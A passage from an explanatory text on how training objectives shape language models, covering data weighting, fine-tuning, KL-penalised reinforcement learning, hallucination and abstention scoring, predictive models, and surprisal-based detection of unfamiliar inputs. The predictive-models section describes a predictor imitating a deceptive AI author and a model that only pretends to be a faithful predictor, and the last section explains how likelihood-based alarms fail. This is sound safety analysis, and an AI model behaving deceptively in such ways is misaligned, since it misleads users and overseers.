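The model with the lowest loss is now q = p_w. Suppose that, in the first example, a filter removes half of the texts with the wrong answer and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those with the right one. The wrong answer's share then falls from 20 to 11.6 per cent.

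A developer can't tell from the loss whether the filter was good. This filter lowers the entropy of the answers from 0.72 to 0.52 bits, but a filter that removed every correct answer would lower it to zero. The developer has to choose the weights by judging the texts, for example by deciding which publishers are reliable, and the model's predictions will reflect that judgement.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, measured the effect of changing the weights by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films, and fine-tuned language models on biographies. In the bigram models, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50 per cent as the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from zero to 100 per cent. The slope is about a half rather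 than one, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

Miao and Kearns then repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5 per cent. This cut false statements by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They call the method deliberate miscalibration because they measure calibration against the original distribution of facts. One can also describe it as shifting trust to a distribution in which some facts are more common. They see the result as a reason to question removing all duplicates. The experiments on discovery suggest a possible drawback, since a model that puts more probability on familiar facts has less left for new ones.

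### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces web text with responses that demonstrators have written. If the demonstrators answer the question from the first example wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model with the lowest expected loss will also answer it wrongly 5 per cent of the time, regardless of the error rate in the web text.

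Demonstrators also know different things from the model. Suppose a demonstrator looks up an obscure birthday that wasn't in the pretraining data. The model can lower its loss on that response by stating a birthday it doesn't know, which is the habit the developer wants to remove. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them.

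Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The model generates a response x, a person or program gives it a reward r(x), and training raises the expected reward over the model's own outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[r(x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

Cross-entropy training raises the log-probability of texts drawn from the data distribution p, giving each text equal weight. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts, the reward determines their weights, and p no longer appears in the objective. If nothing else constrains the model, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward.

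Developers often add a constraint by subtracting β · D(q || q_ref), a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started from. The optimum is then

$$q^*(x) \;\propto\; q_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, D(q || q*). Some of the trust in the original data survives through the reference model. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, and that β is 0.5. If graders give the right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the probability of the wrong answer falls to 3 per cent. If the graders share the misconception and reverse the rewards, it rises to 65 per cent.

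The reward also determines when a model should abstain from answering. Most benchmarks reward guessing, but if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores zero, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75 per cent.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the average scores on 4,326 factual questions, using prompts that didn't mention the scoring.

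| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's score when errors carried a penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can abstain only when guessing could hurt its score. When they did this in their tests, the check improved the average score at every penalty, including zero.

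Abstention also has drawbacks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5 per cent by abstention means discarding 52 per cent of its correct answers, because calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) adds that abstention can't fix errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate their effects by experiment.

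### Models that only predict

Reinforcement learning makes the reward the standard, so some alignment researchers have considered relying on prediction alone. Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could safely use a powerful model that only predicts its data. Such a model has no goals of its own in the world. Users would control it by conditioning, which means choosing a context and reading what the model predicts will follow. For example, they could supply the start of a research project and ask for the report written a year later.

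The main argument for this approach is that prediction is a simple objective. Training can produce a network that does well on its objective for some other reason, such as pursuing a different goal that good predictions help it reach. Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely with prediction than with more complicated objectives. They also assume the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can, rather than steering events to make later predictions easier. Training on a fixed corpus supports this assumption, because the model can't lower its loss by changing the corpus.

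The model predicts what the data will contain. Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training data to a camera. Events in the world lead to text on the internet, which developers then scrape, filter and split into tokens. A user can ask what follows if the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but can ask what follows if the diamond is really there only by finding observations that would imply it.

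A serious difficulty is that the predicted author may be another AI. Suppose a user asks for an outstanding research report from a future year. Say that 10 per cent of reports from that year are by AI systems, and that an AI system's report is twenty times as likely as a person's to be that good. The probability that the author is an AI system is then

$$\frac{0.1\cdot 20}{0.1\cdot 20 + 0.9\cdot 1} \approx 0.69$$

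The better the work a user requests, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI system. If that system would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction of its report is also deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can keep the model predicting what people would write. This is harder if the training data mix human and AI text, and some datasets, such as TinyStories, are written entirely by language models.

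Low loss also doesn't determine what a model does with inputs outside p, since contexts that never occur have no weight in the average. If a context occurs once in a billion, an excess loss of 100 nats there adds only 0.0000001 nats to the average. A faithful predictor, an agent that only pretends to be one, and a loose collection of rules of thumb could all have the same loss. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model known only to have been trained on prediction "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". Their case for treating a model as a pure predictor therefore needs evidence about how the network works inside, and they are unsure whether that description still fits after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

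Requests for superhuman research are likely to fall outside p, since nobody has written such research yet. The approach would be most valuable for these requests, but it has to rely on generalisation to answer them.

### Surprisal as an alarm

A model may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so it would help to detect them. An obvious method is to train a second model on trusted data and flag any input with high surprisal under that second model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) showed that this can fail completely.

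Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for an image, was trained on one set of images, and its surprisal was measured on a second set. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of things like dogs and trucks, SVHN photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST images of clothing, and MNIST images of handwritten digits. The table gives surprisal in bits per dimension, meaning per colour value of each pixel. The last column gives the surprisal of the second set under a Glow model trained on images of that same kind.

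| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images | Foreign images, own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 images, which include dogs and trucks, assigned lower surprisal to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The difference was about 3,300 bits per image, or a little over one bit for each of an image's 3,072 dimensions. Two other types of model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers didn't assign lower surprisal to CIFAR-10 images.

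*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. The decomposition of cross-entropy explains why. If foreign data come from a distribution r, their average surprisal under the model q is

$$H(r,q) = H(r) + D(r\,\|\,q)$$

A large divergence D(r || q) shows that the images are foreign, but a low entropy H(r) can more than offset it in the total surprisal. By the last column of the table, the entropy of the house numbers is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension, so their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This is overwhelming evidence that they are foreign, but it can't be seen from the total surprisal alone. Extracting it requires a model of the foreign data, which someone watching for unknown threats doesn't have.

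*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) offered another explanation. Samples from a distribution usually don't come from where its density is highest. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 15 bits, but it occurs about once in 38,000 attempts. Most attempts produce around ten tails. Each sequence with exactly ten tails has a surprisal of 47 bits, so it is much less probable than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences.

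By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal of a long sequence of tosses is close to the entropy, which is 0.47 bits per toss. The sequences for which this holds form the typical set. A better alarm should therefore respond to unusually low surprisal as well as unusually high surprisal. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test that compares an input's likelihood with the likelihoods the model normally gives. The test detected the foreign images in several of the cases where the simple threshold had failed.

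The test still reduces each input to a single number, its surprisal. A sequence of ninety heads followed by ten tails looks as if someone swapped the coin. But its surprisal is 47 bits, the same as for any other ordering of those flips, so the test accepts it.
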